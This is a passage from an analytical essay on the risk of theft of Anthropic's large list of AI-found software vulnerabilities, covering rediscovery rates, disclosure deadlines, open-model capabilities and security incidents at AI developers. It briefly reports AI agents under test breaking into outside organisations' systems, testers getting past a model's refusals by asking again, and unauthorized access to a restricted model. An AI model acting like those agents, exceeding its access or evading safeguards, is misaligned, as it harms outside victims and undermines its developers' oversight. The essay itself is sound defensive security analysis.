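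Daniel Stenberg, the maintainer of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, has given the most detailed public criticism of the reports themselves. He said in November that he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Garrity looked at the 34 that were public and found that curl had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed the other nine. Earlier in the year, Mythos had reported five findings in curl, one of which was a vulnerability.

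Other evidence is more favourable to Anthropic. Professional testers checked 97 findings, all rated high or critical, that an early version of OSS Scanner had made in 48 projects. Anthropic, which published the results itself, said 85 met its standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other reports and one was wrong. Arapov said the reports OpenSSL received, including unedited ones, were "as good and sometimes better than what we get from people". Stenberg's figures come from a single project, and the quality of reports may vary a lot between projects and levels of severity, so both his figures and Anthropic's could be accurate.

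Garrity also doubts that the flaws are very dangerous. He traced 442 entries in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, to Anthropic's work, and knew of only two that attackers had used. But flaws normally enter the catalogue after somebody has reported them, and often after a fix exists, so his count can't show how useful the secret flaws still in the backlog would be to a thief.

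Some of the published flaws were clearly serious. One in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine. Another let an outsider run code, without logging in, on computers that use the FreeBSD operating system. Garrity's criticism makes the backlog look smaller and less uniform than it does from Anthropic's headline numbers, but it would still be worth stealing, because a thief would need only a few flaws like these.

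### How long the flaws stay secret

Under its March 2026 policy, Anthropic aimed to publish a flaw 90 days after reporting it, or sooner if a patch came out, though it would usually withhold the technical details for 45 days after the patch. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) also allowed extensions. In June, Garrity identified ten flaws that were still secret more than 90 days after Anthropic reported them. In November, Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days to deal with overdue flaws of high or critical severity before it published them.

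Anthropic announced shorter disclosure deadlines on 16 November. Maintainers will have 30 days to fix serious flaws that it reports from 1 January 2027 and 45 days to fix others, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. The company said it could no longer assume that others were unlikely to find the same flaws. Google's Project Zero is also shortening its deadline, from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028.

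Shorter deadlines reduce the time during which only people with access to the record can use a reported flaw. They also increase the number of flaws that become public before a patch exists, since maintainers who couldn't keep up with a 90-day deadline will struggle with 30. The new policy does not cover findings that no human has reviewed, and a deadline cannot start until Anthropic reports the flaw. The roughly 28,000 candidates that probably nobody outside the company has examined could therefore stay on its list indefinitely.

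## What is a stolen list worth if a model can find the flaws again?

Someone who stole Anthropic's list would want to use it quickly, because a stolen flaw loses value once the software's maker fixes it, somebody else finds it, or a victim notices an attack that uses it. The Firefox flaw that a thief had probably read about in Mozilla's bug tracker lasted about ten days before a user reported the attack. A patch can take much longer to have its full effect, as when WannaCry spread through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed 59 days earlier.

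AI could speed up the rediscovery of stolen flaws, and the effect on the thief depends on who finds them. A defender who finds a flaw will usually try to get it fixed. A rival attacker will leave it open, so the thief loses only exclusive use of it, although more attacks also make it more likely that somebody will notice the flaw. If models as capable as Mythos Preview become common and defenders use them to find the same flaws within weeks, a stolen list might soon be worth very little.

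### How often did people find the same flaw before AI?

In the best-known estimate, Ablon and Bogart used BUSBY's records to calculate that its exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years after the discovery of the flaw. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, other people found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the flaws in the stockpile. The figure was below 1 percent over 90 days and 40 percent over the whole 14 years.

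Exploits that BUSBY had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, as one would expect if sellers like Toropov offered the same exploit to several buyers. Ablon and Bogart found no clear sign that the type of flaw, the platform or access to the source code predicted how long an exploit would last, but they had too few dead exploits to rule out an effect.

The two headline figures are hard to reconcile. If others found flaws at a constant 5.7 percent a year, the average life would be about 17 years, but an average life of 6.9 years implies a loss of about 13.5 percent a year. The 5.7 percent is a median and the rate varied widely, so a few years with high rates could have shortened the average life. Some exploits may also have been lost in other ways, such as when the researcher who found the flaw published it.

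Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, got higher rates from a different kind of record, a collection of more than 2,600 flaws, mostly serious, that people had reported in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and the encryption software OpenSSL. At least two separate parties had reported 12.7 percent of the flaws overall. The share was 10.8 percent for Chrome, 14 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Android, but only 2 of 57 flaws for OpenSSL.

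These figures are revised from the study's first version, which covered more than 4,300 flaws and put the rate at 15 to 20 percent, as Naked Security reported. Herr and his colleagues had relied on the "duplicate" label in Chrome's bug tracker, but many of those duplicates came from Google's own automatic testing system reporting the same bug more than once, and others came from one person reporting a bug twice. When the researchers counted only reports from two different parties, the rates for Chrome and Firefox fell by about three percentage points.

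The two studies differ partly because they looked at different flaws. BUSBY's researchers looked for flaws that governments would pay to use, while thousands of people look for bugs in Chrome and Android, often for a bounty and with similar automated tools. Ablon and Bogart suggested that private exploit developers and public bug hunters look for different flaws by different methods, which would keep the overlap between their finds low.

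The studies also counted different events. Ablon and Bogart recorded a rediscovery when a flaw became public. Herr and his colleagues recorded one when a second person reported the flaw to the software's maker before the details came out, since people have little reason to report a bug that is already public. Neither study could count an attacker who found a flaw and kept it secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* made this objection to the RAND study in 2017, noting that critics of government stockpiles worry most about adversaries who work in secret.

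The Shadow Brokers' files offered a rare chance to check whether others had found the flaws in a secret stockpile. Herr and colleagues noted that of five serious flaws in the leak, others had already found one in use and the software's maker had patched it. They warned against reading much into a 20 percent rate based on five flaws. Another problem with this method is that a copied exploit looks like a rediscovery, as the Chinese copy of the NSA's EpMe did for four years.

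A later RAND report, based on publicly catalogued flaws, estimated that flaws in IT infrastructure last about three years on average, longer than those in other kinds of software. The estimates depend a lot on whose flaws the researchers counted. Anthropic's list is more like the bug reports that Herr and his colleagues studied than like BUSBY's stockpile, since it covers popular open-source software that many other people are scanning with similar tools. The higher rates are therefore probably the better guide to Anthropic's list, even before allowing for AI.

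### How fast would a stolen list go stale?

Suppose that each flaw has the same chance, p, of being found by somebody else in any given year. The chance that nobody finds it in one year is 1 − p, and the chance that nobody finds it in t years is (1 − p)^t. The share of a list that others will have found after t years is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^t

For 90 days, t is 90/365, or about 0.25. The table also covers three years, roughly how long Anthropic would need to work through its unreported candidates at its recent pace.

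| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Found by others after 90 days | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (Ablon and Bogart) | 1.4% | 5.7% | 16% |
| 20% (close to Herr and colleagues' Android figure) | 5.4% | 20% | 49% |
| 75% (illustrative) | 29% | 75% | 98% |

The 75 percent is an assumption, chosen to show what a very high rate would mean. Nobody has measured the yearly rate since models began finding flaws in bulk. After 90 days, even at that assumed rate, a thief who stole 1,000 flaws would still have about 710 that nobody else had found, compared with about 986 at the rate from BUSBY's records.

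The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the rate never changes, and the older data contradict both assumptions. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. At a constant rate of 20 percent a year, only about 9 percent of a year's rediscoveries would come in the first month. Many second finders were probably looking in the same place at the same time. The Heartbleed flaw, for example, had been in OpenSSL for just over two years when a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it within days of each other.

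The same would probably be true of a stolen list. Others would quickly find the easy flaws, and the rest would last longer than the formula predicts. A thief who waited would have a shorter list of flaws that are harder to find, which a skilled attacker may well prefer.

### What has 2026 shown so far?

Some of the flaws Anthropic reported were no longer secret. In September Garrity counted 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, about 9 percent of the 202 fixed findings then listed in Anthropic's ledger. In one case, AISLE, a company that uses AI to find flaws, had found and supplied a fix for an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it.

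The 18 cases can't be turned into a yearly rate. The ledger gives details mainly for fixed flaws, so it leaves out the thousands that were still open and that perhaps nobody else had found. Some maintainers may also have removed a flaw while rewriting the code, without realising it was a security problem. The cases do show that a thief loses something by waiting, because each of the 18 flaws would have been losing value while it sat on the list.

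Between 8 September and 2 November, the number of ledger entries that Anthropic had marked as duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600. VulnCheck treated the jump as confirmation that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's findings wait. But Anthropic had said that many of its own reports described the same bugs, and the ledger doesn't show how many of the duplicates repeat another Anthropic finding and how many match somebody else's. Only the second kind shows that other people find the same flaws. Herr and his colleagues had to correct their Chrome data because they had made the same mistake of counting both kinds together.

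Several groups have tried to find the best-known flaws that Mythos Preview found, using cheaper models. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes tests at AISLE on the FreeBSD flaw that let an outsider run code without logging in. The researchers extracted the faulty function, explained its purpose to eight small or inexpensive models, and asked them to look for security problems. All eight found the flaw. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens, the fragments of text that models process.

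The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder, because finding it requires reasoning about what happens when certain numbers grow too large for the space reserved for them. Only one of the eight models worked out the full attack. Another, which had analysed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, labelled the OpenBSD code "robust". Researchers at Vidoc, another security company, also had uneven results. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in three out of three runs and that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 missed it every time.

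Critics objected that AISLE had made the test too easy. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* pointed out that the models had received the relevant code along with context and hints. A commenter in the discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the task to telling a needle from a single straw. Someone looking for an unknown flaw has to search the whole codebase, which may contain millions of lines.

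The models also raised many false alarms. After an outsider pointed this out, AISLE gave six models the corrected version of the FreeBSD function, three times each. They wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs, and only one model was right every time. Fort accepted the criticism and said it supported his main point, that the system that chooses the code and checks the answers matters more than the model itself.

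AISLE's *System Over Model* addressed the complaint about searching an entire codebase. The company built a tool that does this, and it repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw using small models. It also found new bugs in FreeBSD that the maintainers confirmed. AISLE sells a competing service, so it has an interest in showing that customers don't need Mythos, but it has published the tool and others can test it.

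*Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing* (Ottenheimer, 2026), which is strongly critical of Anthropic's claims, collects further replications. Niels Provos, who wrote the faulty OpenBSD code in 1998, found the flaw again with publicly available models. Another researcher found the FreeBSD flaw with two open models on a single consumer graphics card. Ottenheimer also reported that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had fixed the same faulty code in 2007 and that FreeBSD had never applied the fix, so the fix was probably in the models' training data. If so, the FreeBSD flaw was unusually easy to find, and finding it is little evidence of whether models can find the harder flaws on Anthropic's list.

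All of these researchers knew there was a flaw to find, and could adjust their tools until they found it. A real rediscovery is harder, since the searcher doesn't know whether the code contains a flaw. AISLE found the OpenSSL flaw before Anthropic had reported anything, so that find is better evidence than all the replications of the FreeBSD flaw. The new bugs that AISLE and Provos found show that cheap models can find real flaws, but not that they would find the same ones as Mythos.

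### The list, the weights and access to the model

Anthropic holds other things that might tempt a thief more than the list. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* argued that the incentive to steal the company's model weights had risen significantly. Someone with the weights could search any software for flaws, including software that Anthropic has never scanned. A thief could also use the model without the weights by stealing an authorized user's login or key.

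| | The list of flaws | The model weights | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the thief gets | Details of particular flaws, some of which specialists have already checked | The ability to search any software, without the developer watching | The same ability, within the limits the developer sets |
| How long it lasts | Until maintainers fix each flaw or others find it | Until openly available models are as good | Until the developer notices and closes the account |
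| How hard it is to move | Easy, since the records are mostly text | Harder, since the files are very large and need specialised hardware | Nothing to move |

The list is much smaller than a model. Even if each of the 37,966 entries took up 100 kilobytes, which would be long for a text record, the whole list would be under 4 gigabytes and fit on a cheap thumb drive. Anthropic hasn't published the size of its models, but DeepSeek R1, one of the open models in AISLE's tests, has 671 billion parameters, or about 670 gigabytes at one byte each. Thieves have taken similar amounts before. Phineas Fisher took about 400 gigabytes from Hacking Team, and Schulte copied a terabyte from the CIA. But a transfer of that size takes longer and is easier to spot, and the thief then needs a rack of expensive chips to run the model.

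The weights would also free the thief from the developer's controls. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who keeps a model on its own computers can monitor its use, block accounts, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model. The developer permanently loses these options once anyone can download the weights. AISI was writing about models that companies release openly, but a developer would have no more control over a stolen copy.

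Anyone using stolen access would have to work under those controls. The developer can see the requests and, on public versions of its models, blocks many of the most dangerous ones. A member of Project Glasswing has fewer restrictions, so a member's login would be worth much more than an ordinary customer's. Access is also the easiest of the three to take back if the developer finds out about the theft.

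The weights are therefore the most valuable thing to steal for a state that has the hardware and wants to keep finding flaws for a long time. The list suits a thief who lacks that hardware and wants results immediately. It also saves the thief work that the weights or access would not, because Anthropic has already paid for the scanning and six security firms have confirmed about 6,000 of the findings.

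### How far behind are models that anyone can download?

How long the list and the weights stay valuable depends partly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026 AISI estimated that two of the leading ones, the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. In 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

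In AISI's first kind of test, models attempted 70 separate problems, such as finding and exploiting a flaw or taking a program apart to see how it works. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The second kind was a simulated attack on a company network in 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model that was released seven months earlier and was not among the best at the time, so its lag on this test was longer than the headline range.

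Both open models were inexpensive and easy to misuse. A long run of the network attack cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a request, but the testers got past this by asking again.

AISI compared the open models with closed ones from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had measured. It warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will make the same jump on the same schedule. Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, was an early test, and it did not come close to the leaders.

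AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), asked Kimi K3 to write exploits for 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the best American models reached full control, meaning they could run code of their choice, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none. Kimi K3's average score, which gives credit for partial progress, was 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2 and, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, 76 percent for the best American models.

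The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get those results. They did not need to do this for Kimi K3, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. It also completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, so it is dangerous to a small, badly defended company even though it struggles with Chrome. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular also found that the model did better than earlier open models but had no verified successes on the company's harder set of problems.

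The gap in exploit writing may last longer than gaps in other skills. A US official has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on an Anthropic model's answers. The Decoder pointed out that Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on those answers would learn from few expert exploits. This is a hypothesis, and a developer that wanted a good hacking model could train one directly.

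### Would the list still matter if everyone had the models?

The case for thinking that a stolen list will soon hardly matter has four premises:

1. Models good enough to find the flaws on the list will soon be available to everyone.
2. People who use those models will find mostly the same flaws.
3. Finding the flaws again will cost little more than stealing them.
4. Defenders will be among those people, and they will get the flaws fixed before a thief can do much harm.

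If all of this is true, the thief gains only a short head start. In April Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that open models would catch up at finding bugs in "something like six months". Anthropic shortened its deadlines in November because of the risk of rediscovery. The FreeBSD replications suggest that some searches already cost very little.

The argument's main weakness is its claim that everyone will find mostly the same flaws. A model that can find flaws won't necessarily find a particular one, and the models in AISLE's tests disagreed sharply about the OpenBSD code. If popular software contains a great many flaws, two searchers could each find hundreds and have only a few in common. Stamos said he didn't know whether the pool of flaws is huge but finite, or whether each new model will uncover kinds of flaw that nobody had imagined. In the second case,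 the flaws on the list that were hardest to find would stay secret until others had a model as good as the one that found them.

A stolen list would also save a thief money. Running a cheap model over a large codebase produces many suspected flaws, and somebody has to test them. Attackers can tolerate more false alarms than a volunteer maintainer can, since they need only a few flaws that work and can try them on their own machines. But even with help from six outside firms, Anthropic calls its human capacity the bottleneck, and a thief who took the confirmed findings would skip the testing.

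Better models could even make the list more valuable for a while. In the exploit test that Kimi K3 failed, a model starts from a known flaw and has to build a working attack, much as somebody holding a stolen report would. The best American models managed this about half the time on Chrome, one of the world's better-defended programs, and much of the software on Anthropic's list is probably easier to attack. When open models reach that level, a criminal who could not have used a written report in 2015 may be able to give it to a model and get an exploit back. The same models will help other people rediscover the flaws, so the thief's advantage would be greatest before defenders catch up.

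Defenders may not catch up quickly, because finding a flaw again doesn't fix it. Maintainers are already behind, with more than 4,000 reported flaws that have no known patch, and a second report of the same flaw gives them more to read. Garrity thought it reasonable to expect that, before the flaws Anthropic had found were fixed, other researchers would independently find many of them, but worried more about how many attackers would find and use first.

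Fixes also take time to reach users, and attackers can move faster. In October 2026 attackers were exploiting a flaw in Rejetto's file server, a program for sharing files over the web, within a day of its disclosure. Hacking Team's Flash exploits spread about as fast in 2015, but attackers got those ready-made. At that speed, even people who update within a week are exposed, and a thief who has the report can start before the disclosure.

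Many devices never get the update. Ablon and Bogart called flaws "immortal" if the product's maker no longer issues fixes, and such flaws keep their value however many people find them. Routers, medical equipment and industrial machines often stay in use long after the fixes stop. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*, even experienced military and intelligence hackers still mainly use exploits that are already known. Patched flaws on a stolen list would therefore still be useful, but a thief could get many equally useful ones from public sources for free.

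The argument also treats the list as a whole, whereas a thief may need only one flaw. Suppose a spy agency steals a list with five unpatched flaws in a program that its target uses, and that others find flaws at the illustrative rate of 75 percent a year. The chance that others have found all five after a year is 0.75^5, or about 24 percent. The agency would then have about a 76 percent chance of still holding at least one that nobody else has found. After 90 days, the same calculation gives a 99.8 percent chance. The agency's chances would be worse if the five flaws were similar, because a model that found one would probably find the others.

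## How could a developer's findings be taken, and what would limit the loss?

There is no known case of anyone stealing vulnerability reports from a frontier AI developer. But people have obtained other private material from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, most of it ordinary company material such as messages, documents and source code. A list of flaws is a similar kind of file, so these incidents are the best public evidence of how well a developer might protect one.

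The lack of a known theft is only mildly reassuring. Anthropic has been finding flaws in bulk only since early 2026, and Trenchant did not learn that any of its code had leaked until 30 months after Williams first approached a broker.

### Break-ins from outside

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of its technology's design from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to a New York Times report summarised by Carrier Management (2024). Executives told staff and the board that April. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer or partner data, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system*. A company that decided on the same basis whether to disclose the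 theft of a list of flaws might also stay silent, since the people at risk would be users of other organisations' software.

Security researchers broke into both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, using AI for much of the work. In July, three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to get into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a November Reuters story in The Indian Express. They also reached some internal systems, including the repository that holds most of OpenAI's code. OpenAI thanked them and said it had acted to make similar attacks less likely. It said the repository contains no model weights and that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with stricter controls.

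In October Cathedral, a start-up that sells cyber operations to the US government, told Anthropic that it had got into the company's internal systems. Cathedral was taking part in a programme in which Anthropic pays outsiders to report its security flaws. Cathedral's researchers had tried for several days to break in directly and failed. Its AI agents then took less than 12 hours to find a way in through flaws in business software that Anthropic gets from other companies, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

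The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and Slack messages, including some about the company's most advanced models. Anthropic said they had entered a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems but had not reached source code or model weights. It also said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. It kept the affected services off until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws, according to Inc. Russia, which relayed a Washington Post story.

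Anthropic thought Cathedral, which sells protection against such attacks, had exaggerated the consequences for national security. Alex Stamos, who now runs security at the AI company Cognition, studied Cathedral's findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software better.

Both groups of researchers reached the kind of system where notes about a flaw could easily end up, for example in a message asking a colleague to look at a crash. Neither group got model weights. Anthropic may keep the findings themselves somewhere much better protected, and nothing in its statement suggests that Cathedral reached them.

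### Files left open by mistake

Anthropic has also exposed material without a break-in. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March 2026 that anyone with some technical knowledge could download close to 3,000 unpublished files from the system behind the company's website. The system made every upload public unless somebody marked it private. The files included a draft announcement of Mythos.

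Anthropic blamed human error and closed the gap after Fortune magazine, which published the story, pointed it out. The company said the files did not involve its core infrastructure or customer data. Nolan (2026) also reported that days later Anthropic accidentally leaked about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool.

A similar mistake could expose flaws directly. Anthropic reveals the details of each finding in its public ledger once the finding's disclosure period ends, so a person or program has to decide repeatedly which records are safe to publish. Anthropic (2026) describes a way to withhold a report again after publication, but this can't recover copies people have already downloaded.

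### Employees and AI agents

The clearest case of an insider at a frontier AI developer is Google software engineer Linwei Ding. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, and a later indictment raised the number to more than 1,000. The files described the chips and software Google uses to train large models. He downloaded the material to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before leaving Google, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). By then he had founded an AI company in China.

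In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The judge later set the espionage counts aside because the evidence did not show that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. Business Today reported an additional fine of $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reported $2,500. Ding's prison term was much shorter than the 87 months given to Williams, who pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets, so the penalty for copying a developer's files can be fairly light.

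In October 2026, US agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in a conference room that executives used. According to a court filing, he had also used an AI tool meant for employees to find documents about executives' travel. No court has yet tested these allegations.

Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that anyone with access to its code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The size and complexity of the main repository may have deterred some insiders from stealing, but an AI agent can now search it for them. OpenAI says it has since restricted access to sensitive work. A list of flaws would be easy to use even without an agent, because the developer has already sorted it by severity.

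The agents are also becoming a new kind of insider, since developers give them access to internal systems and they may use it in ways nobody intended. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, OpenAI agents under test broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its models had got into outside organisations' systems.

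### Contractors, partners and suppliers

*Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (Bloomberg, 21 April 2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. One worked for an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the group guessed where to find the model with the help of information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The users reportedly said they were curious, and there is no sign that they attacked anyone.

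Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that vendor, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

Anthropic gave a fuller account in a later risk report, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* summarised. A few contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an API key, a string of characters that lets a program use a model. The route was open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic closed it within 90 minutes of an outside tip. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data. The dates suggest this is the incident Bloomberg reported, although the two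 accounts describe the method of access differently.

The response was fast, but Anthropic's monitoring apparently had not caught the contractors. David Lindner, the head of security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos through Anthropic's partners, which made a leak almost inevitable. He also said that China must already have gained access, but the only evidence he offered was how easily an online forum had done so.

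Lindner's point about numbers also applies to the findings. Employees of six outside firms check them, and the maintainers of 680 projects receive some of them. According to CNA, Anthropic has since October sorted the organisations that get its models with fewer safeguards into three tiers, each with its own security controls, and it vets members of the least restricted tier together with the US government. It would be hard to vet hundreds of volunteer maintainers this way.

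Companies that only process a report can also lose it. In November 2026, The Hacker News reported in *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* that attackers had stolen users' prompts from three firms that host AI models. None of the three was a frontier developer, but a maintainer who pastes a bug report into a hosted model to check it gives the host a copy, and few maintainers would know how well the host protects it.

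### Capture in use

An exploit can be captured when it is used, but this is hardly a danger for flaws that a developer only wants fixed. The risk would be greater if an agent broke into a real organisation during a test, since the victim's logs may record what the agent did. When a defender finds a flaw, attackers more often learn about it from the patch. Google researchers think attackers may be using AI to turn patches and public announcements into exploits more quickly, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

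### What RAND's security levels cover

The best-known security standard for AI developers covers model weights. In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which sets five security levels according to the attackers each should stop. In a summary of the same title, Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways of attacking the weights.

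| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of those agencies when the theft is a top priority |

Schulte and Williams were both insiders, so a store would have needed to be at SL3 or above to have a good chance of stopping them. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) write in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that attackers at SL5 have state infrastructure and expertise years ahead of what is publicly known, and they have drafted detailed requirements for data centres at that level. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national effort to reach SL5, so he evidently doubts that companies would get there soon on their own.

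Developers do not publish the security level they have reached, as a speaker noted in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights hosted by the research group FAR.AI. Their public statements are less specific. OpenAI told Reuters in November 2026 that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states, without specifying which of them it could stop.

Anthropic has been more specific. One version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, committed it to withstand corporate espionage teams, except for a small number with state backing or extreme skill, which is roughly SL3. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued that the company was breaking this commitment because teams at Amazon and Google could extract its models' weights if those companies were willing to risk their business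 and reputation. This is a fair objection to the policy's wording, but neither company has an obvious reason to steal the weights.

A developer that protected its weights at SL3 might still keep its list of flaws in an ordinary bug tracker with weaker protection. RAND's later framework for protecting methods and design knowledge, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to covering such a list. It notes that this knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that some of it can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. It lists 44 ways of attacking this knowledge, and its main defence is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the information they need. Its top two security levels could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on remote work and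 travel.

A developer could keep most of its findings in one database, as it can keep weights in a few data centres, but a single finding is short enough to memorise. The developer also has to send findings to outsiders, whereas it tries to keep weights and trade secrets inside. Neither RAND framework covers flaws in other people's software, and under the newer one, each organisation decides which knowledge is worth protecting.

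### Keeping a shorter list

A thief can only take what the developer has kept. The average number of open flaws on a list is the number that arrive each day multiplied by the average number of days each one stays there:

open flaws = arrivals per day × average days until a fix

Anthropic has been learning of about 3.2 patches a day. If it reported flaws at that rate and maintainers took 90 days to fix each one, about 290 reported flaws would be open at any time, compared with the 4,458 that had no known patch in November. The realistic number is somewhat higher, because Anthropic misses some patches and maintainers reject some reports, but it is still far below 4,458.

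Reporting faster would not shorten the list by itself. Anthropic finds about 91 candidates a day and reports about 21, so sending them all immediately would more than quadruple the reports maintainers receive from it. The flaws would still be unfixed, and copies of the reports would be in more mailboxes. Anthropic says it tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports, so how fast volunteers work determines how long many flaws stay on the list. Anthropic suggests fixes where it can, which saves maintainers some work, but someone still has to check that a fix doesn't break anything else.

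A developer could also stop storing candidates that nobody will check soon. It could scan only as much code as its reviewers can handle, or delete old candidates and scan again later with a better model. Rescanning would take computing time. Either approach would also leave flaws in the software that the developer might have fixed sooner, although an unread candidate doesn't help anyone fix them. Anthropic has to keep the text behind its ledger's hashes, but the ledger has only about a fifth as many entries as the list of candidates, so Anthropic has made no such public commitment for most of them.

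Shorter disclosure deadlines also have a drawback for users. Hacktron's AI agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote support software. One group of attackers was using it within four days of its publication, and five more groups followed within a week. Google's researchers counted 10,740 newly published flaws in August 2026, up from 5,045 in January, and saw attackers use only one in 431 of those published during the year. A hospital's IT department still has to work through all the published flaws to be sure of fixing the few that attackers use.

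### Working exploits and who can open what

Most of the value of BUSBY's stockpile was in its finished exploits, so a defender could limit the loss from a theft by not building exploits, or by deleting each one after testing. Most of Anthropic's candidate vulnerabilities are unchecked notes, so the journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Platformer quoted in April, was probably overstating it when she said that a private company now had powerful exploits for almost every well-known piece of software.

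Without working exploits, maintainers would need longer to verify reports, and a developer that never tries to build an exploit may underrate a flaw, as F5 did with one in BIG-IP. A reasonable compromise would be to build exploits only where the severity is in doubt and to store them apart from the written reports. Keeping only written reports will also offer less protection as models get better at turning them into exploits.

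Splitting access would limit how much one thief could take. If the six outside firms each reviewed an equal share of the 6,376 findings, a thief with one firm's records would get about 1,060 of them. The CIA's most finished tools probably stayed out of WikiLeaks' hands because they were in a separate, better-protected folder.

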